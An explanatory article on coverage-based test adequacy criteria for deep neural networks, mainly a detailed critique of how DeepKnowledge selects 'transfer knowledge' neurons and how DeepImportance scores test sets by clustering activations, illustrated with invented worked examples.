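# Testing deep neural networks by how well the tests exercise generalisable knowledge

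## What it means for a neural network to be tested enough

Testing a deep neural network means running the trained network on chosen inputs to find the ones it gets wrong. No test set can hold every input the network will meet in use, so engineers need a way to judge whether their tests are enough. A test adequacy criterion is a rule that scores how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system. The first criterion made for neural networks dates from 2017. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) counted 89 papers on such criteria and their uses up to April 2025 in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. Of the criteria in their survey, 87.3% draw on what happens inside the network.

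In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) proposed a method of the same name with a narrower target than most. It scores tests only on the neurons that appear to transfer what the network learned in training to a different kind of data. The method builds on older ways of counting neurons and is partly a reaction to them.

### A trained classifier and its neurons

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The usual small example is a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grey-scale square of 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is 784 brightness values. The network outputs a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest score is its answer.

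Between input and output lie layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write this as

N(X) = σ(Σ wᵢ · Nᵢ(X) + b)

where Nᵢ(X) is the output of the i-th neuron of the previous layer on input X, wᵢ is the weight on that connection, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. It belongs to a neuron and an input together: the same neuron may give 0 for a picture of a 1 and 3.2 for a picture of an 8.

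A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights by adjusting them to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels of the training images. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that separates faces from cars. Typically, neurons in its early layers respond to edges and colours, and neurons in its later layers respond to noses, eyes, wheels and headlights, although one cannot always match a neuron to a single feature. The networks in this literature vary greatly in size. Pei and colleagues count 52 neurons in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, 268 in its larger relative LeNet-5, and 94,059 in ResNet50, which classifies photographs.

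A test of a neural network consists of an input and the answer the network ought to give. Software engineers call the source of the right answer an oracle. Without one, a tester cannot tell whether the network's output is correct. A person can easily supply the answer for a handwritten digit, but other tasks are harder. Pei and colleagues give the example of a security professional who cannot tell whether a file is malicious without executing it. They instead run several networks built for the same task on one input and treat any disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues also found a driving network that steered left on one road image and right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

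Engineers usually summarise a test run by its accuracy, the share of test inputs the network answers correctly. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) argue in *DeepGauge* that accuracy depends heavily on how representative the test data are. A network may score 99% on images that resemble its training images and still fail on the images that matter in use. Adequacy criteria address this problem by scoring the test set instead of the network's answers. Criteria based on activations are also practical because they can be computed without labels.

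### Why a neuron is not like a line of code

The idea of scoring tests this way comes from ordinary software. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that at least one test executes, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its "if" statements that at least one test produces. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number, but a coverage report will show that the faulty line never ran. High coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a line can work on one input and fail on another. Engineers still take coverage seriously. Ma and colleagues cite a European space-software standard that requires 100% statement coverage at its two critical levels.

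An engineer learns almost nothing about a neural network from ordinary code coverage, because the program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and the rules that matter are in the weights. Pei and colleagues checked fifteen networks and found that ten randomly picked test inputs executed every line of each network's Python code. They therefore counted neurons instead of lines, reasoning that a neuron, like a statement, transforms the output of what came before it into the input of what comes after.

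The analogy between neurons and program statements is loose, and this affects every score based on it. A test may skip a statement, but a neuron computes a value on every input. As Usman and colleagues point out, nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and differences in behaviour come from differences in the values. Counting "covered" neurons therefore requires choosing how large a value has to be, and nothing in the network determines that threshold.

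Researchers also disagree about whether neurons can be counted one at a time. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to extract its own feature independently of the others. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) rejects the comparison between neurons and program statements on the ground that a neuron is not an independent computing unit, and argues that it is better to measure the correlations between neurons. An experiment by Pei and colleagues partly supports both views. They took 100 pairs of MNIST images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits, and counted the neurons of LeNet-5 that both images in a pair activated. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Images of the same digit shared 74.2 of these on average, and images of different digits shared 45.9, so activations carry some information about the class. But even images of different digits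 share more than half of their active neurons (calculated from the published averages), which is hard to reconcile with treating each neuron as a separate rule.

Pei and colleagues argue for neuron coverage with another example, which also shows the difficulty with counting single neurons. Suppose a face-or-car network has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", and it mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. An image of an ordinary face activates the first neuron and an image of a red car activates the second, so these two tests cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error. More generally, *NPC* (2022) states that it is unclear whether activating one more neuron triggers any new decision-making behaviour.

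### Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria

Neuron coverage (NC), the criterion that Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. With N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test inputs and t for the threshold,

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". That must be a slip, because the experiments in the same paper count a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold on at least one input. Under the printed formula, adding a test could lower the score but never raise it.

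Ma and colleagues wanted a finer measure. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, low(n) and high(n). The range between the two is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it is a corner case. k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of all k × |N| sections that the tests reach, where |N| is the number of neurons. Each neuron also has two corner-case regions, one below low(n) and one above high(n). Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of these 2 × |N| regions that the tests reach, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of the |N| upper regions that they reach. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. This k is unrelated to the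 k in KMNC.

A small invented case shows how the scores differ. A layer has four neurons, A to D, and on the training data the activation of each ran from 0 to 1. Four test images give these activations:

| Test image | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| x₂ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| x₃ | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| x₄ | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

With the first three images and a threshold of 0.5, neurons A, B and C each pass the threshold at least once and D never does, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. KMNC with k = 4 divides each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into four equal sections. The activations of A, B and D each fall into two sections and those of C into one, so the images cover 7 of the 16 sections, or 43.75%.

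Adding x₄ leaves neuron coverage at 75%, because D is still below the threshold, but raises KMNC to 10/16, or 62.5%. Top-1 coverage rises from 25% to 50%, because C is the most active neuron on the first three images and B is the most active on the fourth. NBC and SNAC remain at zero because no activation has left the training range. A fifth image on which A reached 1.2 would bring SNAC to 1/4 and NBC to 1/8. If these were ReLU neurons, NBC could never exceed 50%, because a ReLU output cannot fall below 0.

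Coverage scores depend heavily on the chosen thresholds and section counts. In the invented case, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 raises neuron coverage for the first three images from 75% to 100%. Real networks behave similarly. On the full MNIST test set, Usman and colleagues found that the neuron coverage of LeNet-1 fell from 100% at a threshold of 0 to 61.9% at 0.2 and 23.81% at 0.75. Its KMNC was 95.0% with 10 sections per neuron and 60.23% with 1,000. *NPC* describes a trade-off: a criterion that is too coarse misses some of the decision logic, and one that is too fine needs a huge number of inputs. Each image can reach only one section of each neuron, so with 10,000 sections per neuron, a setting that Ma and colleagues tried, a test set of 10,000 images could cover every section only if no two images fell into the same section of any neuron. Missaoui and colleagues, who use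 these criteria for comparison, set the neuron coverage threshold at 0.7, the number of sections at 10 and the k of top-k coverage at 3.

Coverage percentages from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the architecture and test images have the same names. A score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same trained network under the same settings. For LeNet-1 on the MNIST test set at a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues report neuron coverage of 57.7%, while Usman and colleagues report 23.81%. The two groups do not seem to have counted the same units, as their figures correspond to 30 out of 52 neurons and 10 out of 42 (calculated from the published percentages). Their networks also had different weights, since they reached 98.33% and 90.6% accuracy. The gap is wider for SNAC, with 38.5% in Ma and colleagues and 0.87% in Usman and colleagues.

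Counting combinations of neurons would deal with the clown example, but in a large network it can amount to little more than counting images. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most-active neurons across all the layers. With 5,000 photographs and ResNet-50, they found 4,999 patterns at k = 1, almost one per image. A criterion based on combinations therefore has to use only a few neurons, or only a few coarse ranges for each neuron.

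Whether a test set with a higher score also finds more faults is an empirical question. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that it does when the score is neuron coverage.

### Generalisation and data from elsewhere

Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs the network was not trained on, and it is harder for some inputs than for others. The 10,000 MNIST test images are new to the network, but they come from the same source as the training images and resemble them in style, size and background. Researchers call such data in-distribution (ID), where "distribution" means how often each kind of input occurs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ systematically from the training data, and a change from ID to OOD data is called a distribution shift.

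An ordinary test set contains hardly any distribution shift, which helps to explain some of the scores above. Usman and colleagues attribute their networks' very low NBC and SNAC to test sets distributed much like the training sets. When the tests resemble the training data, few activations fall outside the range observed on that data.

Missaoui and colleagues distinguish synthetic from natural shift. Synthetic shift comes from altering existing data by computer, for example by adding noise, and natural shift comes from previously unseen data. In their example, for a network trained on images of pedestrians to detect people, images of people cycling would still be ID, but images of people partly hidden behind a car would be OOD. Another engineer might well classify the cyclists as OOD, because the distinction depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Missaoui and colleagues add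 that the OOD data should share some features with the ID data, such as image size and colour.

One of the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets for a digit classifier trained on MNIST is Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same greyscale format. A network that can only answer with the digits 0 to 9 has no correct answer for a shoe, so accuracy cannot measure what carries over from MNIST to Fashion MNIST, and a different measure is needed.

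Adversarial examples are a kind of synthetic shift in which inputs are altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, so an altered picture of a 7 is still a picture of a 7. This solves the oracle problem because the original label still applies.

Missaoui and colleagues use four methods to make such inputs: the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). All four compute how the loss would change with each pixel and then shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, within a limit on how far the image may move. FGSM does so in a single step. With x for the image, y for its correct label, Θ for the network's weights, J for the loss and ε for the size of the step, the altered image is

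x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(Θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ J is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. BIM takes many smaller steps of this kind and clips the result after each one, so that the image stays within the permitted distance of the original. MIM adds momentum, which means that each step keeps part of the direction of the steps before it. PGD treats the task as a search for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while the size of δ stays at or below ε, and it moves the image back inside that limit whenever a step leaves it.

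These attacks use the network's own weights to find images, close to a given one, that it handles badly. A second dataset is a sample from another source, and nobody chose its images to defeat this particular network. A network can do well on the second dataset and badly against the attacks, or the reverse.

### Testing the neurons that carry over

Neuron coverage, KMNC and the other criteria of Ma and colleagues weight every neuron equally, so a neuron that barely affects the network's answers adds as much to the score as one that most answers depend on. These criteria also don't distinguish neurons that respond to something general, such as the curve of a stroke, from neurons tuned to accidental features of the training images.

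Missaoui and colleagues propose first finding the neurons whose learned behaviour carries over to new data, which they call transfer knowledge neurons. To find them, they compare the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly in an in-distribution (ID) dataset and in an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. They then measure how many combinations of these neurons' behaviours a test set covers, which is feasible because few neurons are selected. They argue that these neurons matter more to correct behaviour under a distribution shift and so should get more of the testing effort.

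In this work, a neuron's "knowledge" is measured by which inputs activate it most strongly and by how much. A neuron "transfers knowledge" when this measurement changes little between the two datasets and the number of such inputs meets a further condition. The measurement does not involve whether the network's answers are correct, so a link between the selected neurons and generalisation in the ordinary sense is a hypothesis that needs separate evidence.

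## How DeepKnowledge finds neurons whose learning carries over

DeepKnowledge adapts its measure of a neuron's knowledge from *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2019), a method for studying language models. *TX-Ray* describes each neuron by the words that activate it most strongly, and compares those words between two collections of text. Missaoui and colleagues, who call their procedure "loosely inspired" by *TX-Ray*, use images instead of words. Several steps that work well for words fail or change meaning when the inputs are images.

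### Describing a neuron by its words

TX-Ray builds on activation maximisation, an older way of interpreting networks that looks for the inputs that produce a neuron's highest activations. One then has to combine these inputs into a single description. Rethmeier and colleagues cite a 2009 warning by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues that naively combining such results over a whole set of images gives nothing interpretable. Words are easier to combine because the same word recurs, so one can average a neuron's activations for it.

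The method feeds a text into the network word by word. For each word, it records the most active neuron and that neuron's activation. Then, for a given neuron, it averages the recorded activations for each word and divides each average by the sum of the averages, which gives each word a share of a total of 1. The words recorded for a neuron are its preferred inputs, meaning the words for which it was the most active neuron.

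In an invented example, a neuron is the most active one on "good" twice, with activations of 1.0 and 3.0, and on "great" once, with an activation of 2.0. Both words average 2.0, so each has a share of 0.5. In another text, the same neuron averages 2.5 on "good", 1.5 on "great" and 1.0 on "fine", which gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares depend only on these averages, not on how often each word occurs.

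To compare the two lists, Rethmeier and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)² )

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of the j-th word in the two texts, and a word missing from a list has a share of 0. For the invented neuron, p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). "Good" adds nothing to the sum, "great" adds (0.707 − 0.548)² = 0.025 and "fine" adds (0 − 0.447)² = 0.2. The sum is 0.225, most of it from the one new word, "fine". Its square root is 0.475, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of about 0.34.

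Rethmeier and colleagues also call the number of distinct words on a neuron's list its length. If a list is empty, the neuron was never the most active one and the Hellinger distance is undefined. They therefore sort neurons by which lists are empty. A "shared" neuron has preferred words in both texts, an "avoided" neuron only in the earlier one, and a "gained" neuron only in the later one. The same labels apply when the text stays fixed and the network changes through training. The code released with the paper computes the distance for shared neurons only.

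Their test of transfer used a small language model with a single layer of 1,500 neurons. They trained it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then ran it without further training on film reviews from the website IMDB, with 400,000 words and punctuation marks from each source. They found that 1,323 of the neurons (88.2%) were shared. One sentence in the paper swaps the two collections, but the rest of the set-up makes clear that the model was trained on WikiText-2.

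This is an easy test for any single neuron to pass, since it only has to be the most active on one word out of 400,000 in each collection. But the figure could have been much lower. Only 544 neurons were shared between the first and the 48th round of training. When the researchers trained the model further to tell positive reviews from negative ones, 675 were shared between the model before and after that training. Between rounds 48 and 49, when the model had almost stopped changing, 1,335 were shared on the same Wikipedia text. So very few neurons fell out of use when the model moved to film reviews.

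The distance is more informative than the count about whether a neuron responds to the same things in both collections. Neuron 637 preferred only a couple of words, and they were different in the two collections. Neuron 1360 preferred "no" in both and added "but" and some film vocabulary in the reviews. Rethmeier and colleagues treat the low distance of neuron 1360 as a sign of transfer. They also warn against comparing the distances of neurons whose lists differ in length, because short lists tend to give higher distances. As the invented neuron shows, one new word can easily account for a fifth of the total when a list has only three words.

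### The same procedure for images

DeepKnowledge starts with a trained network, its training images as the ID data and a second dataset as the OOD data. Besides MNIST with Fashion MNIST, Missaoui and colleagues pair SVHN, which has colour photographs of house numbers, with EMNIST, which has handwritten letters and digits, and CIFAR-10, colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

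1. Run each image xₖ through the network and record the neuron with the highest activation, together with that activation.
2. For each neuron, take the mean activation μₖ over the records for image xₖ. An image for which the neuron was never the most active has no record and so gets a value of 0.
3. Divide each mean by the sum of the neuron's means, pₖ = μₖ / Σₗ μₗ, so that the values form a probability distribution over images.
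4. Do all of this once for the ID images and once for the OOD images, with the same weights.

Missaoui and colleagues call the pass over the OOD images the "ZeroShot" stage, after zero-shot learning, in which a network must handle classes missing from its training data. The weights don't change during this stage, so any difference between a neuron's two distributions comes from the images.

Taking a mean has much less effect here than in TX-Ray, because a common word appears thousands of times in a text, while each image appears once in a dataset. One pass through a fixed network gives one record per image, so the mean is just that record's value. Missaoui and colleagues mention Monte Carlo dropout as an option for getting several records per image. It switches off a random selection of neurons on each pass, so a different neuron may be the most active. They do not give a number of passes.

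The word "neuron" also covers more units here than in some earlier work. Missaoui and colleagues report 920 transfer knowledge neurons for LeNet-1, while Pei and colleagues counted only 52 neurons in the whole network. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and DeepKnowledge probably counts each position as a separate neuron. If so, each neuron responds to a pattern in only one place, and a curve moved a few pixels to the left activates a different neuron. The network may then recognise the curve well in new images even though its individual neurons appear not to generalise.

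### One most active neuron from the whole network

Algorithm 1 picks the most active neuron across all trainable layers. TX-Ray compares neurons within one layer, where activations have similar scales. Activation scales can differ greatly between layers of an image classifier, and Missaoui and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. A layer with large activations can therefore contain the most active neuron for every image.

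In the invented case below, neuron A belongs to an early layer, and B and C belong to a later layer with larger activations.

| Image | A | B | C | Recorded neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | B |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | C |
| x₃ | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | B |
| x₄ | 0.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | C |

Neuron B gets the distribution 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₃. Neuron A gets an empty distribution, although it separates x₁ and x₃ from the other images more sharply than B does. Algorithm 1 picks the most active neuron for each image, so a neuron with low activations never gets a preferred input. Activation maximisation in its original form would have identified x₁ and x₃ as A's preferred inputs, because it picks the images that most activate a given neuron.

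The scale of a layer can also be arbitrary. In a network with ReLU neurons, suppose we multiply all the weights and biases that lead into a layer by 10 and divide the weights that lead out of it by 10. The layer's activations become ten times as large, but the next layer receives the same sums as before, so the network gives the same answer to every image. Rescaling A's layer this way changes A's activations in the table to 9, 1, 8 and 2, so A replaces B as the recorded neuron for x₁ and x₃, and B's distribution becomes empty. Two networks that behave identically on all inputs can therefore have different transfer knowledge neurons.

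One simple way to avoid this would be to record the most active neuron in each layer separately, as top-k neuron coverage does. Another would be to first divide each activation by the neuron's range on the training data, which k-multisection coverage also uses. Both would change which neurons the method selects, and Missaoui and colleagues report no comparison with either.

### Two datasets with no image in common

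Missaoui and colleagues measure the Hellinger distance between each neuron's ID and OOD distributions. They take a low distance as a sign that the neuron transfers what it has learned, and a high distance as a sign that it doesn't.

For two texts this makes sense because most of the words occur in both. Wikipedia articles and film reviews both contain "no", so one can compare a neuron's share for "no" in the two texts. But MNIST and Fashion MNIST have no images in common. If the sum runs over all the images of both datasets, the ID distribution is 0 on every clothing image and the OOD distribution is 0 on every digit. The distance is then exactly 1 for every neuron that has preferred inputs in both datasets, so it can't be used to distinguish between these neurons.

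Missaoui and colleagues must have done something else, because they report that the distances of their candidate neurons were at most about 0.25. Their printed formula sums over an index j, and they refer to a space of distributions "common to" the two datasets. They don't define this space or explain which OOD image corresponds to which ID image.

Taken literally, the formula pairs images by position, the first ID value with the first OOD value and so on, so the distance depends on the order of the files. In the earlier example, the distance between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) was 0.34. If the same OOD images come in reverse order, the second distribution becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the distance rises to 0.54, although the neuron hasn't changed.

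Pairing by position also ignores what the images show. Suppose a neuron is most active on three digits, with activations of 10, 11 and 9, and on three pieces of clothing, with activations of 21, 19 and 20. Dividing each activation by the sum of its list gives (0.333, 0.367, 0.300) and (0.350, 0.317, 0.333), and the distance between them is about 0.04. DeepKnowledge would count this as excellent transfer, but the calculation doesn't measure whether the digits and the clothes share any feature. Any two lists of equal length with fairly even activations will give a low distance. Sorting both lists by activation before pairing would remove the dependence on file order, but the distance would still only compare how evenly the activations are spread.

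Missaoui and colleagues justify treating the images as comparable by arguing that inputs which maximally activate the same neuron in the two datasets "can be considered semantically similar". This assumes what the distance is supposed to determine. If a digit and a shoe count as similar because they activate the same neuron, then every neuron with preferred inputs in both datasets has transferred something, which leaves nothing for the distance to measure.

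Another reading is that the input features are image pixels, which the paper gives as an example. Pixels would provide a common space for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, since images in both sets have 784 pixels in the same grid. This wouldn't work as directly for SVHN and EMNIST, because SVHN images are 32 × 32 pixels in colour and EMNIST images are 28 × 28, so a tester would have to resize one set. The greater difficulty is that Algorithm 1 records one most active neuron for each xₖ after a full pass through the network, and a network of this kind needs a whole image for a pass. The algorithm has no step that divides the result among the pixels.

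Public sources don't show which reading is right. Missaoui and colleagues posted the preprint on 25 March 2024 and have not revised it. The README of a later package, *DeepKnowledge @Designtime & @Runtime version*, gives commands for installing the tool and estimating coverage, with settings for each use case available on request, but doesn't describe how the tool pairs images from two datasets.

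This step can be made sound, but it needs a judgement about which images resemble each other, and the tester would have to state that judgement openly. Missaoui and colleagues note that their method also works with other distances, and name Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same defect as the Hellinger distance, because it also takes its maximum value whenever two distributions have no element in common. Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the weight of one distribution to turn it into the other, so it can compare sets with no image in common, provided that someone first defines how far apart any two images are. A tester could also sort the images of both datasets into common groups, for example by the strokes and shapes they contain, and use the groups as TX-Ray uses words.

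### Gained, stable and avoided neurons

Missaoui and colleagues require more of a transfer knowledge neuron than a low distance. They also count its distinct preferred inputs, the images with a share above 0, in each dataset. They call a neuron "gained" if it has more preferred inputs in the OOD data than in the ID data, "avoided" if it has fewer, and "stable" if it has the same number. They do this partly to remove neurons that have a low distance but hardly any preferred inputs. The three classes alone don't remove such neurons, since one with one preferred digit and two preferred shoes counts as gained.

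They cite TX-Ray for the three types, but the definitions differ from the original ones, in which only an empty or non-empty list matters. The differences are easiest to see with some invented counts:

| Preferred ID inputs | Preferred OOD inputs | Class in TX-Ray | Class in DeepKnowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | gained | gained |
| 30 | 40 | shared | gained |
| 40 | 40 | shared | stable |
| 40 | 30 | shared | avoided |
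| 40 | 0 | avoided | avoided |
| 0 | 0 | none (never preferred) | stable |

TX-Ray calls a neuron gained if it was idle before, so a gained neuron has no Hellinger distance. Most of the neurons DeepKnowledge calls gained would be classed as shared in TX-Ray, and DeepKnowledge classes a neuron that was never the most active on anything as stable. A finding about gained neurons in one paper therefore doesn't apply to the other.

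The counts also depend on how many images each dataset has. With one pass per image, every image adds one preferred input to exactly one neuron, so the neurons' counts add up to the number of images. Suppose a tester uses the 60,000 MNIST training images as ID data and 800 pictures of clothing as OOD data. A neuron that is the most active on 1% of the images in each set has 600 preferred digits and 8 preferred pieces of clothing. It counts as avoided, although its share of the images is the same in both sets. To count as gained, it would have to be the most active on more than 600 of the 800 pictures, or over 75%. If the OOD set were the larger one, the same neuron would count as gained.

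Missaoui and colleagues used 800 OOD images in their comparison of OOD datasets, but did not give the number of ID images alongside that figure. Rethmeier and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using the same amount of text from both collections. Their counts also grow more slowly than the amount of text, because they count a repeated word only once.

When the datasets are the same size, the neurons that gain preferred inputs gain as many in total as the other neurons lose. A neuron that gains them was the most active one more often on the OOD images than on the ID images. Missaoui and colleagues infer that such neurons "can specialize in the new domain", but there are simpler explanations. A picture of a coat has far more bright pixels than a handwritten 1, so a neuron that responds to large bright areas will be the most active more often on clothes, whatever it learned about digits.

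### The recommended setting

Missaoui and colleagues recommend selecting gained neurons with a Hellinger distance above 0.01 and up to 0.05. They chose this range by comparing its coverage scores with those for 0.10 to 0.15, 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.25, not by checking whether the selected neurons help the network to generalise.

The lower limit of 0.01 is useful because Missaoui and colleagues set a neuron's distance to 0 when one of its distributions is empty and the distance is undefined. They interpret a distance of 0 as perfect transfer, so without the limit, a neuron that was never the most active one on any OOD image would get the best possible score. The limit removes all such neurons, but it also removes any neuron whose preferences really did stay the same. Marking the undefined cases as undefined, or leaving them out as the TX-Ray code does, would avoid that loss.

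The same upper limit applies to every neuron, however many preferred inputs it has. This goes against Rethmeier and colleagues' warning about lists of different lengths, and it favours neurons that are the most active one on very many images.

It also fits badly with the requirement that a neuron be gained. A gained neuron has more preferred inputs in the OOD data than in the ID data, so at least one OOD input must be left unpaired. If the unpaired inputs hold a share s of the OOD distribution, the Hellinger distance is at least √(1 − √(1 − s)). For a distance of at most 0.05, s can be no more than about 0.5% (calculated from the printed formula). If the neuron's activations on its preferred inputs are roughly equal, it needs about 200 or more preferred OOD inputs to keep the share of a single unpaired input below 0.5%.

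The published numbers are hard to reconcile with this. If each of 800 OOD images has one most active neuron, at most four neurons can have 200 preferred images each. Yet Missaoui and colleagues report between 12 and 87 transfer knowledge neurons for OOD sets of 800 images, in an experiment that they say uses the same settings as before. With 87 neurons, each has on average at most about nine preferred images. An image without a partner would then have to activate its neuron about twenty times more weakly than the average preferred image does, which is unlikely when that neuron is the most active in the whole network for that image.

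Monte Carlo dropout could explain the difference, but only if each image had about 22 different most active neurons over repeated passes (87 × 200 / 800). The code may also leave out the inputs without a partner when it sums the terms. That would lower the distances, and the result would no longer be a Hellinger distance between two probability distributions.

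## How selected neurons become a coverage score

Missaoui and colleagues' DeepKnowledge selects neurons in a new way, but it takes its method of scoring a test set from the older DeepImportance, which Simos Gerasimou also co-authored. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) pick the few neurons in a layer that contribute most to the network's answers, divide each neuron's activations into clusters, and count how many combinations of clusters the tests reach. DeepKnowledge applies the same clustering and counting to the neurons it selects.

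### Choosing neurons by their part in the decision

DeepImportance finds its neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's answers. It starts from the score the network gives to a class for one image, and divides this score among the neurons of the layer before, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further back, and so on. For a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, the relevance of neuron j is

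Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ · wⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢ · wᵢₖ + ε) ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j on the image, wⱼₖ is the weight on its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that neuron k has already received. The inner sum runs over all neurons i in the same layer as j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the score for "7" is 6 and comes from two neurons. Each neuron's relevance is its contribution to that score. Neuron A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 2. Neuron B has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4, so it contributes 4. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 1.5 would count A and ignore B, although B contributed twice as much to the score.

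DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over the training images and keeps those with the highest totals. Gerasimou and colleagues mostly use 6 to 12 neurons from the penultimate layer, which they expect to hold the most meaningful features.

Unlike DeepKnowledge's selection, selection by relevance does not depend on the arbitrary scale of a layer, because relevance depends on the product of activation and weight, which stays the same when the layer is rescaled.

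Relevance does not separate neurons that support right answers from neurons that support wrong ones. The released DeepImportance code starts from the class the network predicts, regardless of the correct label, so on a misclassified training image the neurons that caused the mistake receive the relevance. This should matter little for the MNIST networks, which are over 98% accurate on the test set, and more for the CIFAR-10 network, which is 77.68% accurate.

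To check the selection, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the pixels that relevance propagation rated highest, up to a tenth of each image, and measured how much the activations of the chosen neurons changed. In LeNet-4 they changed by 4.79 on average, compared with 1.09 for randomly chosen neurons, and in LeNet-5 by 4.18 compared with 0.93. The gap is large, but they used the same technique to pick both the pixels and the neurons, so some gap was to be expected. Neurons with large activations can also change more. The experiment measures how sensitive the neurons are to certain pixels, but not how much the network's answers depend on those neurons.

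### Dividing activations into clusters

An activation can take any value on a continuous scale, so testers divide the scale into ranges to count a neuron's behaviours. k-multisection coverage uses ranges of equal width and lets the tester choose how many. DeepImportance derives the number and widths of the ranges from the training data. For each selected neuron, it collects the activations on all the training images and runs k-means on them, which groups them into k clusters so that each value lies close to its cluster's mean, called the centre.

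The tester would normally have to choose k. DeepImportance instead tries several values and keeps the one with the highest silhouette index. For an activation t, let A(t) be its average distance to the other activations in its cluster, and B(t) its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The index is the average over all activations of

s(t) = (B(t) − A(t)) / max(A(t), B(t))

and comes close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart.

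One distant group of activations can hide a smaller distinction that may matter to the network. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0.2, 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.2. Grouping the four low values and the two high ones into two clusters gives an index of 0.875, while grouping neighbouring pairs into three clusters gives 0.849. The index is higher for two clusters, so a test image that gives this neuron 1.1 counts the same as one that gives it 0.1.

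Gerasimou and colleagues argue that the clusters correspond to semantically different features. The silhouette index can't establish this because it measures only the gaps between numbers, not what the images in each cluster have in common. Gerasimou and colleagues leave further validation of the clusters to future work.

The released code settles some details that affect the score:

- It tries two, three and four clusters for each neuron. An older function in the same file tries two to five.
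- In a fully connected layer it discards activations of exactly 0 before clustering. A ReLU neuron that stays at 0 for a test image then falls into its lowest cluster, together with images that activate it weakly.
- A neuron in such a layer with fewer than ten non-zero activations gets a single cluster.
- In a convolutional layer it averages the outputs of one set of weights over all positions in the image, and treats the average as one neuron.

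Missaoui and colleagues describe the same combination of k-means and the silhouette index, also applied to the training data, and report two to five clusters per neuron.

### Counting the combinations

A cluster combination consists of one cluster from each selected neuron. Apart from ties, each image reaches exactly one combination, the one whose cluster centres are nearest to the neurons' activations by Euclidean distance. The squared distance is a sum with one term per neuron, so picking the nearest centre for each neuron separately gives the nearest combination. The DeepImportance code uses this method.

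Write g(x, S) for the combination that image x reaches on a set of neurons S, and cₙ for the number of clusters of neuron n. For a test set T, the two scores are

Importance-driven coverage(T) = |{g(x, I) : x ∈ T}| / ∏ cₙ, with the product over all n ∈ I

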